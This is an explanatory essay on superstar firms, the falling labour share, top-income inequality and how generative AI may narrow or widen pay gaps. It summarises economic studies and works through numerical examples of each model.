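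### How labour's share falls when sales move

Labour's share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, rather than to owners as profit, interest or rent. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, link its decline to a simple relationship. For any one firm,

labour's share of value added = labour's share of costs / markup,

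where the markup is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. If labour makes up 66% of costs, a firm with a markup of 1.1 pays its staff 60% of the value it adds, and a firm with a markup of 1.65 pays them 40%. The most productive firms can undercut their rivals and still have the largest markups, because buyers usually react less to price changes when prices are low.

Suppose an industry has one firm of each kind and adds $100 million of value a year.

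| | Pay at the ordinary firm | Pay at the superstar firm | Labour's share of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $48 million of $80 million (60%) | $8 million of $20 million (40%) | 56% |
| After sales move | $30 million of $50 million (60%) | $20 million of $50 million (40%) | 50% |
| After sales move and both markups shrink | $31 million of $50 million (62%) | $21 million of $50 million (42%) | 52% |

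In the second row, labour's share falls by six points although neither firm pays workers a smaller fraction of its value added. In the third row, sales may have moved because competition got tougher, which also reduces firms' markups. In the full model, the effects of the shift in sales and the smaller markups cancel out exactly if firms' productivity follows a Pareto distribution, and labour's share falls only if productivity is more skewed than that.

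Autor and colleagues studied census records from 676 American industries between 1982 and 2012. The four largest firms' share of sales in the average industry grew by about 14 percentage points in retail and about 6 in manufacturing. Meanwhile, labour's share of value added in manufacturing, including benefits, fell by 18.5 points. The labour share of the average surviving manufacturer fell by only 0.2 points. Almost all of the decline came from a stronger link between large size and a low labour share among the survivors.

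That tendency can grow even if no sales move between firms. Suppose a firm with 80% of an industry's output cuts its labour share from 60% to 50%, while its small rival stays at 60%. The industry's labour share falls by 8 points, and the method attributes 3 of them to reallocation. Some of the reallocation was also between industries. When Autor and colleagues separated this out, reallocation between firms in the same industry accounted for 10.3 of the 18.5 points.

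The link between concentration and payroll's share of value added is consistent but weak. Across manufacturing industries, a ten-point rise in the four largest firms' share of sales went with a fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share. Concentration rose by about six points, which explains only about one point of the 16-point fall in payroll's share. Outside manufacturing, where the census lacks good data on value added, reallocation lowered the ratio of payroll to sales in every sector, but other changes more than offset this in services and finance.

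Concentration could also rise because weak competition protects large firms, not because they are better. Autor and colleagues doubt this is the main cause, because the industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth, and Europe followed similar trends despite having stricter competition authorities.

### Who gets what labour loses

*The Macroeconomics of Superstars* (Korinek and Ng, 2017) models the superstar as an innovator who pays a fixed cost to write software that does part of an industry's work. She owns the software and can copy it for free. The paper's example is a travel website that replaces thousands of travel agents.

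Suppose traditional firms charge $100, which just covers their costs. If the software lets the innovator produce for $90, she can sell at just under $100 and keep nearly $10 per sale. She gains from cutting the price further only if the extra sales make up for the smaller margin. With a demand elasticity of 4, her most profitable price is a third above cost, so she starts cutting once her cost falls below $75. At a cost of $60, she charges $80.

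The table applies this to a whole economy in which every industry has one such innovator. It leaves out the fixed cost and sets output and wages at 100 before automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Innovators' share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 111 | 10% | 100 |
| 25% | 133 | 25% | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 25% | 150 |

At first, innovators take the entire gain and wages do not change. Beyond 25%, buyers gain from lower prices, innovators' share stops growing and wages rise in line with output. Competition lowers the limit on innovators' share, so with two equally efficient innovators in each industry, their combined share would stop growing at 12.5%.

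All workers are identical in this model, so it explains a gap between innovators and everyone else, but not gaps among employees. Korinek and Ng see signs of the first stage in an estimate by the economist Simcha Barkai. Between 1984 and 2014, the shares of American GDP going to labour and to ordinary capital each fell by about 7 percentage points, while the share going to profits above the normal return on capital rose by 14. They interpret most of that rise as superstar profit, but weaker competition would have produced the same figures.

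Labour's share has since fallen further. It was 52.8% of American business output outside farming in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a drop of a little under one percentage point (FRED, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). A broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, was 49.6% in the same quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 below half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

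A falling labour share raises inequality mainly because capital income is more concentrated than pay. If the top 1% received 12% of labour income and 40% of capital income, moving 10% of national income from labour to capital would raise their share of national income by 2.8 percentage points.

The fall in labour's share of income came too late to explain most of the rise in top pay. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Most of the gap between the highest American wages and the rest had opened by then. The latest decline in labour's share may also have causes unrelated to superstar firms. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that the AI boom lowers demand for labour by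 diverting investment into data centres, which employ very few people.

### Better-paying firms or better-paid workers

Superstar firms could also widen pay gaps among employees. In *Firming Up Inequality*, Song, Price and colleagues (2019) used American earnings records from 1978 to 2013 to separate pay differences between firms from those within firms. They measured inequality by the variance of the logarithm of earnings, which depends on percentage gaps in pay. Two-thirds of the rise in inequality came from growing differences in average pay between firms, and one-third from growing gaps within them.

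Top earners had colleagues who also did well. In a 2016 draft of the study, the real earnings of workers in the top 1% rose by 94% between 1981 and 2013, and their colleagues' earnings rose by about 70%. For workers at the median, the figures were 13% and 16%.

Differences in average pay between firms can grow even if successful firms don't start paying everyone more. Suppose two strong workers earn $100,000 wherever they work and two weaker ones earn $40,000. If each of two firms employs one of each, average pay is $70,000 at both. If the strong workers end up together, the averages become $100,000 and $40,000, although nobody's pay has changed. Song and colleagues call this grouping of similar workers in the same firms segregation.

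Now suppose one of the firms pays all its workers an extra $10,000. If the strong workers gather there, which is called sorting, the people who already earned most also get the bonus, so overall inequality rises. Inequality could also rise if that firm raises its bonus to $20,000 while the other still pays none.

Song and colleagues compared what the same people earned at different employers to estimate how much each change contributed. Segregation and sorting each explained about half of the growth in inequality between firms. The spread of firm-specific pay, the bonus in the example, did not increase. Sorting therefore accounts for about a third of the total rise in inequality, while segregation only turns gaps between colleagues into gaps between firms. In the 2018 version of the study, growing differences in what individual workers can earn at any firm account for 68% of the rise.

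These results count against the idea that inequality grew because superstar firms shared their profits with all their staff, but they do not rule out superstar effects on individuals. A lawyer whose clients' cases became larger would keep her higher pay if she moved to another firm, and so would a graduate whose degree became more valuable. The method therefore includes both pay increases in the 68%.

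Some of the inequality between firms may also come from how companies organise themselves. If a bank outsources its cleaning, its average pay rises and the gap between firms grows. Song and colleagues also define a firm by its tax number, and large companies often have more than one, so one company can count as several firms.

### What happens to staff when rivals innovate

Even if the spread of firm-specific pay has not grown, a company's fortunes affect what its employees earn. In *Winners and Losers*, Green, Kogan and colleagues (2026) followed about 780,000 Americans who had worked for public companies. They valued each patent by how much the company's share price rose when the patent was granted, and compared workers at more and less innovative companies. The table gives the changes over five years associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in innovation.

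| | Company's own innovation | Rivals' innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profits | +5.6% | −4.1% |
| Average worker's earnings growth | +0.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Earnings growth of the top 5% in the industry | +2.6 points | −4.0 points |

Workers' earnings rose by about 0.14% for every 1% increase in profits from their company's own innovation, but fell by about 0.29% for every 1% decrease caused by rivals' innovation. Green and colleagues explain that a growing company shares its gains with new hires, while a shrinking company's losses fall on its existing workers. Rivals' innovation raised the chance of apparently involuntary job loss by 1.87 percentage points for high earners, compared with 0.70 for lower-paid workers.

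The rise of a superstar firm can reduce the pay of high earners at competing firms. In Green and colleagues' model, high earners lose most because they tend to have jobs that suit them unusually well, and their next-best jobs would pay much less. The study covers only workers who started at public companies, and the top 5% of an industry includes many people who would not ordinarily be called stars.

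Large firms may also affect pay outside their own workforce. *Patenting with the stars*, a Brookings working paper on eight decades of American patents, finds that the largest firms' inventions were more likely than other firms' to make workers more useful. This difference was largely limited to high-paid occupations, which makes it a case of skill-biased technical change brought about by superstar firms.

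### Who is at the top

The economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh make the broadest case for scale and talent. In *Wall Street and Main Street* (2010), they estimate that top executives of public companies outside finance made up no more than 6.5% of any of the highest income brackets, from the top 0.1% upwards. People in finance made up at least as large a share. In *It's the Market* (2013), Kaplan and Rauh point out that top pay also rose among lawyers, athletes and hedge fund managers, whose pay isn't set by a captive board. Technology lets all these groups apply their talent to larger audiences or sums of money. For example, a fund manager who charges 1% a year collects $1 million on a $100 million fund and $100 million on a $10 billion fund, for making much the same decisions.

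*Jobs and Income Growth of Top Earners* (2012), by Jon Bakija, Adam Cole and Bradley Heim, identifies top earners' occupations from tax returns. Executives, managers, supervisors and financial professionals made up about 60% of the top 0.1% and accounted for about 70% of the growth in that group's share of income between 1979 and 2005. People in arts, media and sport made up only about 3% of the group. Korinek and Ng note that inequality also grew substantially among the highest earners within each occupation, which the superstar effect predicts. But because most of the growth went to executives and financiers, weak boards and rising share prices are also plausible causes.

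Many people with top incomes own little-known businesses. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick linked 11 million American firms to their owners. They studied businesses whose profits are reported directly on the owners' personal tax returns. A typical one owned by someone in the top 0.1% had about $20 million in sales and 105 employees, and might be a car dealership or a drinks distributor. When an owner retired or died early, profits fell by about three-quarters, so Smith and colleagues treat three-quarters of such profits as a return to the owner's work and skill.

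That finding supports Kaplan and Rauh's view that top incomes depend more on people than on inherited capital. It gives less support to the superstar effect, because a regional car dealer does not serve a national market. When an owner leaves, part of what the firm loses may also be her personal ties with customers. Autor and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that owners taking their pay as profit explains only a minority of the decline in labour's share.

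### How far top shares have risen

Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez's estimates from tax returns started the modern debate about top incomes. In their data, the top 1%'s share of American income stagnated or fell between 1945 and 1980 and then rose steeply. With Gabriel Zucman, they later extended the method to all national income and put the share at about 19% before tax in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), put it at about 14%. After taxes and government transfers, they find the share has changed little since the 1960s.

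Part of the disagreement is about the tax reform of 1986, which encouraged business owners to report profits on their personal tax returns instead of company returns. Top incomes on personal returns then jumped, even where the owners were no richer. Another part is about income hidden from the tax authorities, less of which Auten and Splinter assign to the top than Piketty, Saez and Zucman do. Suppose people report $90 of income for every $10 they hide, and the top 1% report $15 of the $90. If the top 1% also hide a sixth of the $10, their share of all income is 16.7%. If they hide only $0.50, it is 15.5%.

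Payroll records avoid most of this dispute because they don't require estimates of hidden income. They show a large rise in the concentration of wages. If Auten and Splinter are right about total income, the rise in top incomes as a whole is much smaller, but the superstar effect could still help explain the rise in wage concentration.

### Tax cuts and finance

The top American tax rate on salaries fell from 50% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, while the top rate on income such as interest and dividends fell from 70% to 28%. An executive in the top bracket who negotiated an extra $100,000 in salary kept about $50,000 before the cuts and $72,000 afterwards, and so had more to gain from bargaining hard. Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (2014), found that the share of income going to the top rose most in the rich countries that cut their top tax rates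 most, but those countries did not grow significantly faster.

This comparison seriously weakens any explanation based on technology alone, because the same technology reached all of these countries. It is weaker evidence that taxes were the cause, because governments that cut top rates often deregulated markets too. Lower taxes could also strengthen the superstar effect by giving talented people more reason to seek a larger market.

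Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef estimate the role of firm size in finance pay more directly in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012). Until 1990, finance workers earned about the same as similarly educated workers elsewhere. By 2006 they earned 50% more, and the premium for top executives was 250%. Finance had also paid unusually well before losing its premium in the 1930s, when Congress tightened regulation. Changes in firm size explained about a fifth of the executives' premium, leaving a large part to deregulation and other causes.

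### What superstar effects can account for

The answer depends on whether we measure inequality across the workforce or the share of pay going to the very top. Song and colleagues measure inequality by variance, in which a small group counts for little, however high its pay. Suppose a typical member of the top 1% earned $500,000 in 2013, about 14 times the median of $36,000. The growth rates in the 2016 draft then imply that the top 1% earned about 8 times the median in 1981. This increase accounts for only about 13% of the total rise in variance, so superstar effects confined to the top 1% could explain at most that much. Most of the rise in inequality among ordinary employees must have other causes, such as a higher premium on skill.

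Superstar effects could explain much more of the growth in the top 0.1%'s share, but how much is uncertain. The best causal evidence, from Koenig's study of television, concerns entertainers, who belong to a group that makes up only about 3% of the top 0.1%. The total therefore depends on executives and financiers, who account for about 70% of the growth. Scale would explain about 70% of the growth if it explained all of their gains, as Gabaix and Landier argue for chief executives, but only about 14% if it explained a fifth of them, as Philippon and Reshef estimate for the premium in finance. Neither estimate was meant to cover both groups, so these figures only illustrate how wide the range is.

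## What generative AI does to the premium on top talent

In Rosen's model, when one singer can serve every listener, her advantage over a rival is worth the gap in their talent multiplied by the number of buyers. Generative AI can narrow that gap by helping a weaker worker perform almost as well as a stronger one. It can also enlarge the market each person can serve by letting them do or direct far more work.

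### A smaller gap in a larger market

Suppose two editors each handle 50 manuscripts a year. Clients value the better editor's work at $20 more per manuscript, so when her rival charges $60, she can charge $80. AI then halves the gap to $10 by catching most of the rival's mistakes, and lets both edit more manuscripts.

| | Manuscripts each | Better editor's pay | Rival's pay | Difference | Ratio |
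|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | 1.33 |
| Gap halves | 50 | $3,500 | $3,000 | $500 | 1.17 |
| Gap halves, output doubles | 100 | $7,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | 1.17 |
| Gap halves, output quadruples | 200 | $14,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | 1.17 |
| The same, and the rival's price falls to $20 | 200 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | 1.50 |

The better editor's premium in dollars rises only if AI more than doubles the number of manuscripts each can edit. In general, the premium rises only if the market grows by a larger factor than the gap shrinks.

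The ratio between their pay, however, depends only on the gap relative to the rival's price, not on how many manuscripts they edit. With the gap halved, the ratio exceeds its old level once the rival's price falls below $30, half of what it was. A fourfold increase in editing could easily lower the price that far. It would halve the price if the elasticity of demand were 2, and lower it further if demand were less elastic.

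If there are only 100 manuscripts to edit, the better editor can now handle all of them. Her rival will cut her own price to the lowest she would accept, say $5, and the better editor can then charge just under $15. The better editor wins the whole market but earns less than $1,500, well under half of her old income. Top talent faces this danger wherever buyers' attention is limited, as it is for apps and songs.

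### Who gains most when everyone has the same tool

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps between workers comes from a study of 5,172 customer support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025). The agents' employer introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. It raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% or more among novices and less skilled agents, but had little effect on the most experienced. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, adds that agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

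The AI assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so it spread their skill to thousands of colleagues at little extra cost, much as a recording spreads a singer's voice. But a singer can sell her recordings, whereas the agents' employer and its supplier controlled the assistant.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, compared people with different levels of education. In late 2025 they asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose and solve a short business problem presented in an email from a boss. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Among those without the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. Both groups did much better with it, and the gap fell by three-quarters, to 0.14.

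The gap did not close completely, partly because more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant better. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, but they still trailed the more educated users by 0.20 standard deviations. The assistant had much less effect on what people could do alone than on what they could produce with it.

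Neither experiment includes superstars in the economic sense, because experienced support agents and people who have completed most of a degree are large groups. A tool that raises a beginner to the level of a competent colleague does not necessarily bring that colleague closer to the best in the field. The experiments also measure output, which can become more equal without pay becoming more equal.

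### Why the gap can narrow and then widen

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten recent studies of generative AI. Seven found that it narrowed gaps in output, in jobs such as copywriting, legal work and consulting. The other three found that it widened them, in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. Benzell and Myers explain the different results with a model in which a job consists of several tasks and a worker hands a task to AI only when AI does it better than she does.

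In a simple example, two programmers each have to decide what to build and write the code. Each programmer's output is the square root of the product of these two skills. The better programmer scores 9 at deciding and 4 at coding, and the weaker one scores 4 and 1.

| AI's skill at coding | Better programmer's output | Weaker programmer's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
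| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

At first only the weaker programmer uses AI, so she catches up. Once AI codes better than both of them, they differ only in how well they decide what to build. Every further improvement in coding then adds more to the output of the one who decides better. The ratio between their outputs stays at 1.5, half what it was before AI, but the absolute gap ends up larger than it was at the start. An experiment with an early tool can therefore find that gaps narrow even if later versions will widen them.

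AI can also widen the gap from the start if the better worker is worse than her colleague at the task the AI takes over. Suppose her skills are 16 at deciding and 1 at coding, while her colleague's are 1 and 4. She produces 4 and her colleague produces 2. An AI with a coding skill of 4 raises her output to 8 and leaves her colleague's at 2.

Entrepreneurship seems to depend heavily on skill that AI does not supply. In a trial with business owners in Kenya, a chatbot based on GPT-4 improved the results of high performers by 0.20 standard deviations and worsened those of low performers by 0.11, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). The chatbot gave advice, and the owners had to judge which advice suited their business.

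Field studies of software developers disagree about whether AI helps experienced or inexperienced people more. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for the less experienced. But Daniotti and co-authors (2026), in a study of more than 160,000 developers summarised by Cruces and colleagues, found that experienced developers gained the most and beginners hardly gained at all. That study is the best sign so far that AI makes expertise more valuable in ordinary work, although it covers AI-assisted coding in general rather than autonomous agents specifically. When agents work alone for hours, the person mainly plans and checks, so agents might favour experts more strongly than autocomplete does.

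One widely reported result on this side of the argument has to be discarded. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about a machine-learning tool for designing materials at a large company. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* recounts the paper's claims that the tool raised materials discovery by 44% overall and the productivity of the top tenth of scientists by 81%. After an investigation, MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn, according to the university's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* quotes MIT's conclusion that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research".

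### Freelancers after ChatGPT

If AI makes workers' output more alike, clients have less reason to pay extra for the best. Buyers come to see workers as interchangeable and choose among them more by price, which economists call commoditisation. Freelance platforms are a good place to look for this because clients there make a new choice for each job.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed about 92,500 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, writers, proofreaders and copy-editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. Designers and illustrators suffered similar losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022.

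A strong record did not protect freelancers. Among illustrators and designers, those with above-median past earnings lost a further 7% of their jobs and 14% of their income. Among writers, the further losses were only 1.2% of jobs and 2.9% of income, and the income loss was not statistically significant. The three economists later wrote in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that highly skilled freelancers were disproportionately affected. That fits the image results but is too strong for the writing results in the 2023 paper. "Top" here means the upper half of freelancers, most of whom earned little on the platform.

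Siddiq and Zhang (*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, 2026) cover a much longer period, from January 2021 to March 2026, and ask what clients based their choices on. Their data include 49,610 Upwork workers and 2.26 million contracts. For each quarter, they built a model that predicts how much work a person gets, using four kinds of information: the person's self-description, education and employment history, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate.

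They divided each prediction among these four using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the information could enter the model. Suppose the average worker gets two contracts. The model predicts five for a particular worker from her reputation alone, three from her rate alone, and seven from both. If reputation enters first, it adds three contracts and the rate adds two. If the rate enters first, it adds one and reputation adds four. On average, reputation contributes 3.5 contracts and the rate 1.5, which add up to the five-contract difference between her prediction and the average.

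The table compares the most exposed kind of work, translation, with work that AI barely affects.

| Change relative to unexposed work | All quarters after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of profile and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of hourly rate | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Extra change for workers with the strongest profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
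| Extra change for the more expensive workers | −3.2% | −7.9% |

The contributions in the second and third rows reflect demand for a worker's occupation as well as how much clients care about each kind of information. A translator's profile shows her occupation, so if demand for translation falls, her profile will predict less work even if clients compare translators' credentials exactly as before. Siddiq and Zhang accept that the contributions must fall in total when demand falls, but they stress that the contribution of price rose.

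The last two rows are closer to a test of commoditisation, because they compare workers with one another. But the study measures work by the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, which makes the same percentage loss look larger for busier workers. A worker who goes from ten contracts a quarter to eight loses a fifth of their work, as does a worker who had one contract in each of five quarters and loses one of the five. The measure falls by 0.20 for the first and by an average of 0.14 for the second. That difference is as large as the study's estimate for all quarters after ChatGPT. Workers with strong profiles were much busier to begin with, so part of their extra loss may come from how the study measures work. Hui and colleagues use a measure with the same property.

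The shift towards cheaper workers is better evidence, because expensive and cheap workers had more similar amounts of work before ChatGPT, but the shift is statistically clear only in the final year of data. It also counts against the idea that clients had begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality, which would have moved demand towards expensive workers.

Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles only once, in March 2026, and could rebuild only the reputation data for earlier quarters. A worker who cut her rate from $60 to $30 in 2024 therefore counts as cheap even for the quarters when she charged $60. If she cut her rate because work had dried up, the data would make cheap workers look worse off than they were and understate the shift towards them. If the cut won her more work, the data would exaggerate the advantage of having always been cheap, though clients would still be responding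 to price. Workers who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing from the data.

On Freelancer.com, by contrast, reputation became a better predictor of which bidders clients contacted after bidders began using AI to write applications in 2023. Both findings can be true. Clients who can no longer judge bidders by their letters may rely more on reviews when choosing whom to contact, but still care less about quality overall because they expect AI to even out the results.

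### One expert and many helpers

A support agent with an AI assistant still talks to one customer at a time, but someone who directs other people or AI agents can apply her knowledge to all of their work. The more people or agents she directs, the more her talent is worth, just as a singer's talent is worth more with a larger audience.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, built the standard model of this kind of work, called a knowledge hierarchy. Less knowledgeable people handle ordinary problems and pass the hard ones to a more knowledgeable "solver". Suppose each worker faces one problem a day, worth $100 if someone solves it. Workers can solve 80% of problems themselves and earn $80. Each problem they pass up takes a quarter of the solver's day. Twenty workers pass up four problems a day, which fills the solver's time exactly. In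 general,

span = 1/(time per question × share of problems that workers cannot solve).

A solver who can handle 90% of problems lets her team solve 18 a day. After paying the workers $1,600, she keeps $200. A solver who can handle 95% lets her team solve 19 and keeps $300. The second solver knows less than 6% more than the first but earns 50% more, because her extra knowledge applies to twenty people's work.

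In this model, technology that reduces the time a solver spends on each question lets her direct more people, which concentrates pay at the top. Technology that makes knowledge easier to acquire instead reduces wage inequality, according to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg. A chatbot makes knowledge easier for everyone to acquire, while an AI system that sorts and summarises questions for an expert works more like better communication, which saves the expert's time.

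Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, put AI agents into this hierarchy. They assume that computing power is plentiful, so firms can run any number of agents that all solve the same share of problems. An agent that solves 80% of problems could produce $80 a day on its own, and that is what it costs to hire one. A person who directs agents therefore earns

pay = span × $100 × (her share of problems solved − the AI's share).

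The table applies this formula to the two solvers from the example.

| Problems the AI can solve | Agents per person | Pay of a person who can solve 95% | Pay of a person who can solve 90% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | $360 | $320 | $40 |
| 80% | 20 | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| 85% | 27 | $267 | $133 | $133 |

Better AI agents need help less often, so each person can direct more of them. This magnifies the difference between the best person and the nearly best, which is the superstar effect. But both earn less as the AI improves, because their lead over it shrinks. Ide and Talamàs prove that the most knowledgeable people still earn more with such agents than they did before AI existed, as long as the agents cannot solve every problem and helping them takes little enough time.

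The result changes if AI can only give advice. Take a worker who can solve half of all problems and gets help from an AI that can solve 80%. If the AI can't be used for anything else, its advice costs almost nothing, so she earns the full $80. If the AI could also work alone, a firm would have to pay for the time it spends on her questions, and she would earn $70. The experts lose in the advice-only case because they have no agents to direct and may have to compete with the AI as advisers. Total output is also lower than when AI can work alone.

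Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to reconcile the evidence. The customer-support assistant only gave advice, and novices gained most. Agents that do the work themselves should benefit experts, at least until the agents become good enough to help beginners too. When agents know only as much as ordinary workers, beginners can lose both because they compete with the agents and because the best experts turn from helping them to directing AI. Ide and Talamàs cite reports that junior analysts in investment banks have less contact with senior partners as AI takes over their tasks. These reports are anecdotal, and AI tools have become much more autonomous since then.

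### What still takes a person's time

The number of workers a manager can oversee cannot grow forever if some decisions always need a human. In the model in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026), each worker takes up some of a manager's time, and AI can reduce that time only to a minimum. For instance, an editor's AI tools may draft routine briefs, but she still has to decide whether to run a contested story. If each worker takes 10% of a manager's time at first and can never take less than 2%, the manager can go from overseeing 10 workers to at most 50.

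Managers who use AI better reach that limit sooner. Suppose one manager gets four times as much out of the same AI as another. Their spans might be 28 and 17 with a modest amount of AI, and 48 and 43 with a great deal. The better manager's advantage would rise and then mostly disappear. This happens only if the floor is the same for everyone. If good judgement also lowers the floor, the advantage lasts. Farach assumes the floors and has no measurements of them. The 2026 revision withdraws an earlier claim that inequality among managers always rises faster when AI favours skilled managers more.

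Checking AI's output could still take human time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI will soon do almost any task whose results are easy to measure, for little more than the cost of computing. Pay for such work would fall towards that cost, however much training it once required. High pay would go instead to people who can tell whether the output is right and who accept liability if it is wrong. A senior engineer who can reliably approve the work of a hundred agents could, like a singer with a recording contract, sell one person's skill on a much larger scale.

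The argument depends on human checking remaining scarce. Catalini and colleagues expect it to become scarcer, because people learn to check work by first doing it, and AI is taking over junior jobs. They also doubt that AI can safely check AI, since similar systems may miss the same errors. If AI can do this safely, or if firms decide that occasional errors cost less than a checker, the premium disappears. Experts can also weaken their own position by providing the examples that teach AI to do their work, as the best customer-support agents did.

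Evidence that junior jobs are disappearing is mixed. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared American workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in the most exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to other industries and to older workers. But gaps about as large opened after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, before generative AI, and Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the recent decline to AI from their data.

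Part of any premium for skilled AI users may disappear as more people learn to use AI well. When using AI well takes special expertise, progress in AI raises wage inequality, but *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) shows that the effect is smaller when more people have that expertise. People who are good at directing agents in 2026 may owe part of their high pay to how few others have learned to do it.

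### AI that is better than the stars

Everything so far assumes that the best people still outperform AI at something that matters. A recording star in Rosen's model earns far less when her best rival is almost as good, and that rival could just as well be an AI. Once AI music nearly as good as hers sells for next to nothing, her pay depends on her lead over the AI rather than over other singers.

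Models of knowledge hierarchies lead to the same conclusion. A person who can solve 90% of problems has nothing to add once AI can solve 90%, while someone who can solve 95% keeps an advantage only until AI reaches that level. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people are certain to lose if AI can solve every problem. AI could thus raise the pay of the best people for years and then remove their advantage quite suddenly.

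However, an AI that is better than each person at most tasks may still be unable to replace a whole team. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives the example of coders with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and the weaker one holds it back. By the paper's measure, a coder or writer alone scores 1.8, but an equal mix of the two scores 5. An AI with a skill of 4 at each task would score 4, which is higher than any individual but lower than the team.

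The example also shows how one person's pay depends on how scarce the others are. Coders earn 1.49 each in a firm of coders and 4.13 once writers join, although they code no better. Suppose firms can run AI copies as good as the writers, at a cost of 1 each. On the same figures, each coder could keep about 7.3, because she no longer shares the proceeds with a scarce human writer. If AI then learns to code as well as she does, no firm will pay her much more than the cost of another copy. Much of human experts' rent comes from their scarcity, but anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI expert.

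Imas and colleagues think AI agents are still poor at working together, which would explain why economies have changed less than AI's abilities suggest. If agents learn to coordinate better than people do, their model predicts a sudden shift towards very large firms staffed mostly by AI. A star could then lose her job even if no AI matched her ability, because her firm could no longer compete.

Some stars may keep their premium even when a machine does the work better. Some fans enjoy following the same singer as their friends, as well as the music itself, and AI songs still account for little of the listening on Deezer, although few people can tell them from human-made ones. A client who wants a correct tax return has no similar reason to prefer a particular accountant. The superstar effect is therefore likely to last longest where buyers care who did the work.

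### Forecasts of pay gaps

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) make the most detailed case that AI will narrow wage gaps. Their model follows workers as they learn skills and change occupations, and they estimate it using the careers of Americans surveyed since 1979. They used language models to rate how far AI could speed up each task, take it over, or make it simpler for people to do, and considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

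In the moderate scenario, the ratio between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles falls by 24%, and average wages rise by 28%. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from simplification, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they could not do before. Relative wages often fall most in the occupations that gain the most workers, because many more people can now do those jobs. Automation and speed account for most of the rise in average wages but have little effect on inequality.

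However, less skilled workers have been slower to take up AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting it, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15% instead of 24%, and the gain in average wages shrinks to just 0.3%.

We can infer little about superstars from this forecast, because the 90–10 ratio would not change if everyone in the top 1% earned ten times as much. Pay in the model depends on how well a worker's skills fit her tasks, and the model leaves out the size of the market that one person can serve. The forecast also relies on simplification, and the evidence for that comes largely from experiments in which AI assisted people. If AI more often does the whole job, those experiments are a poor guide.

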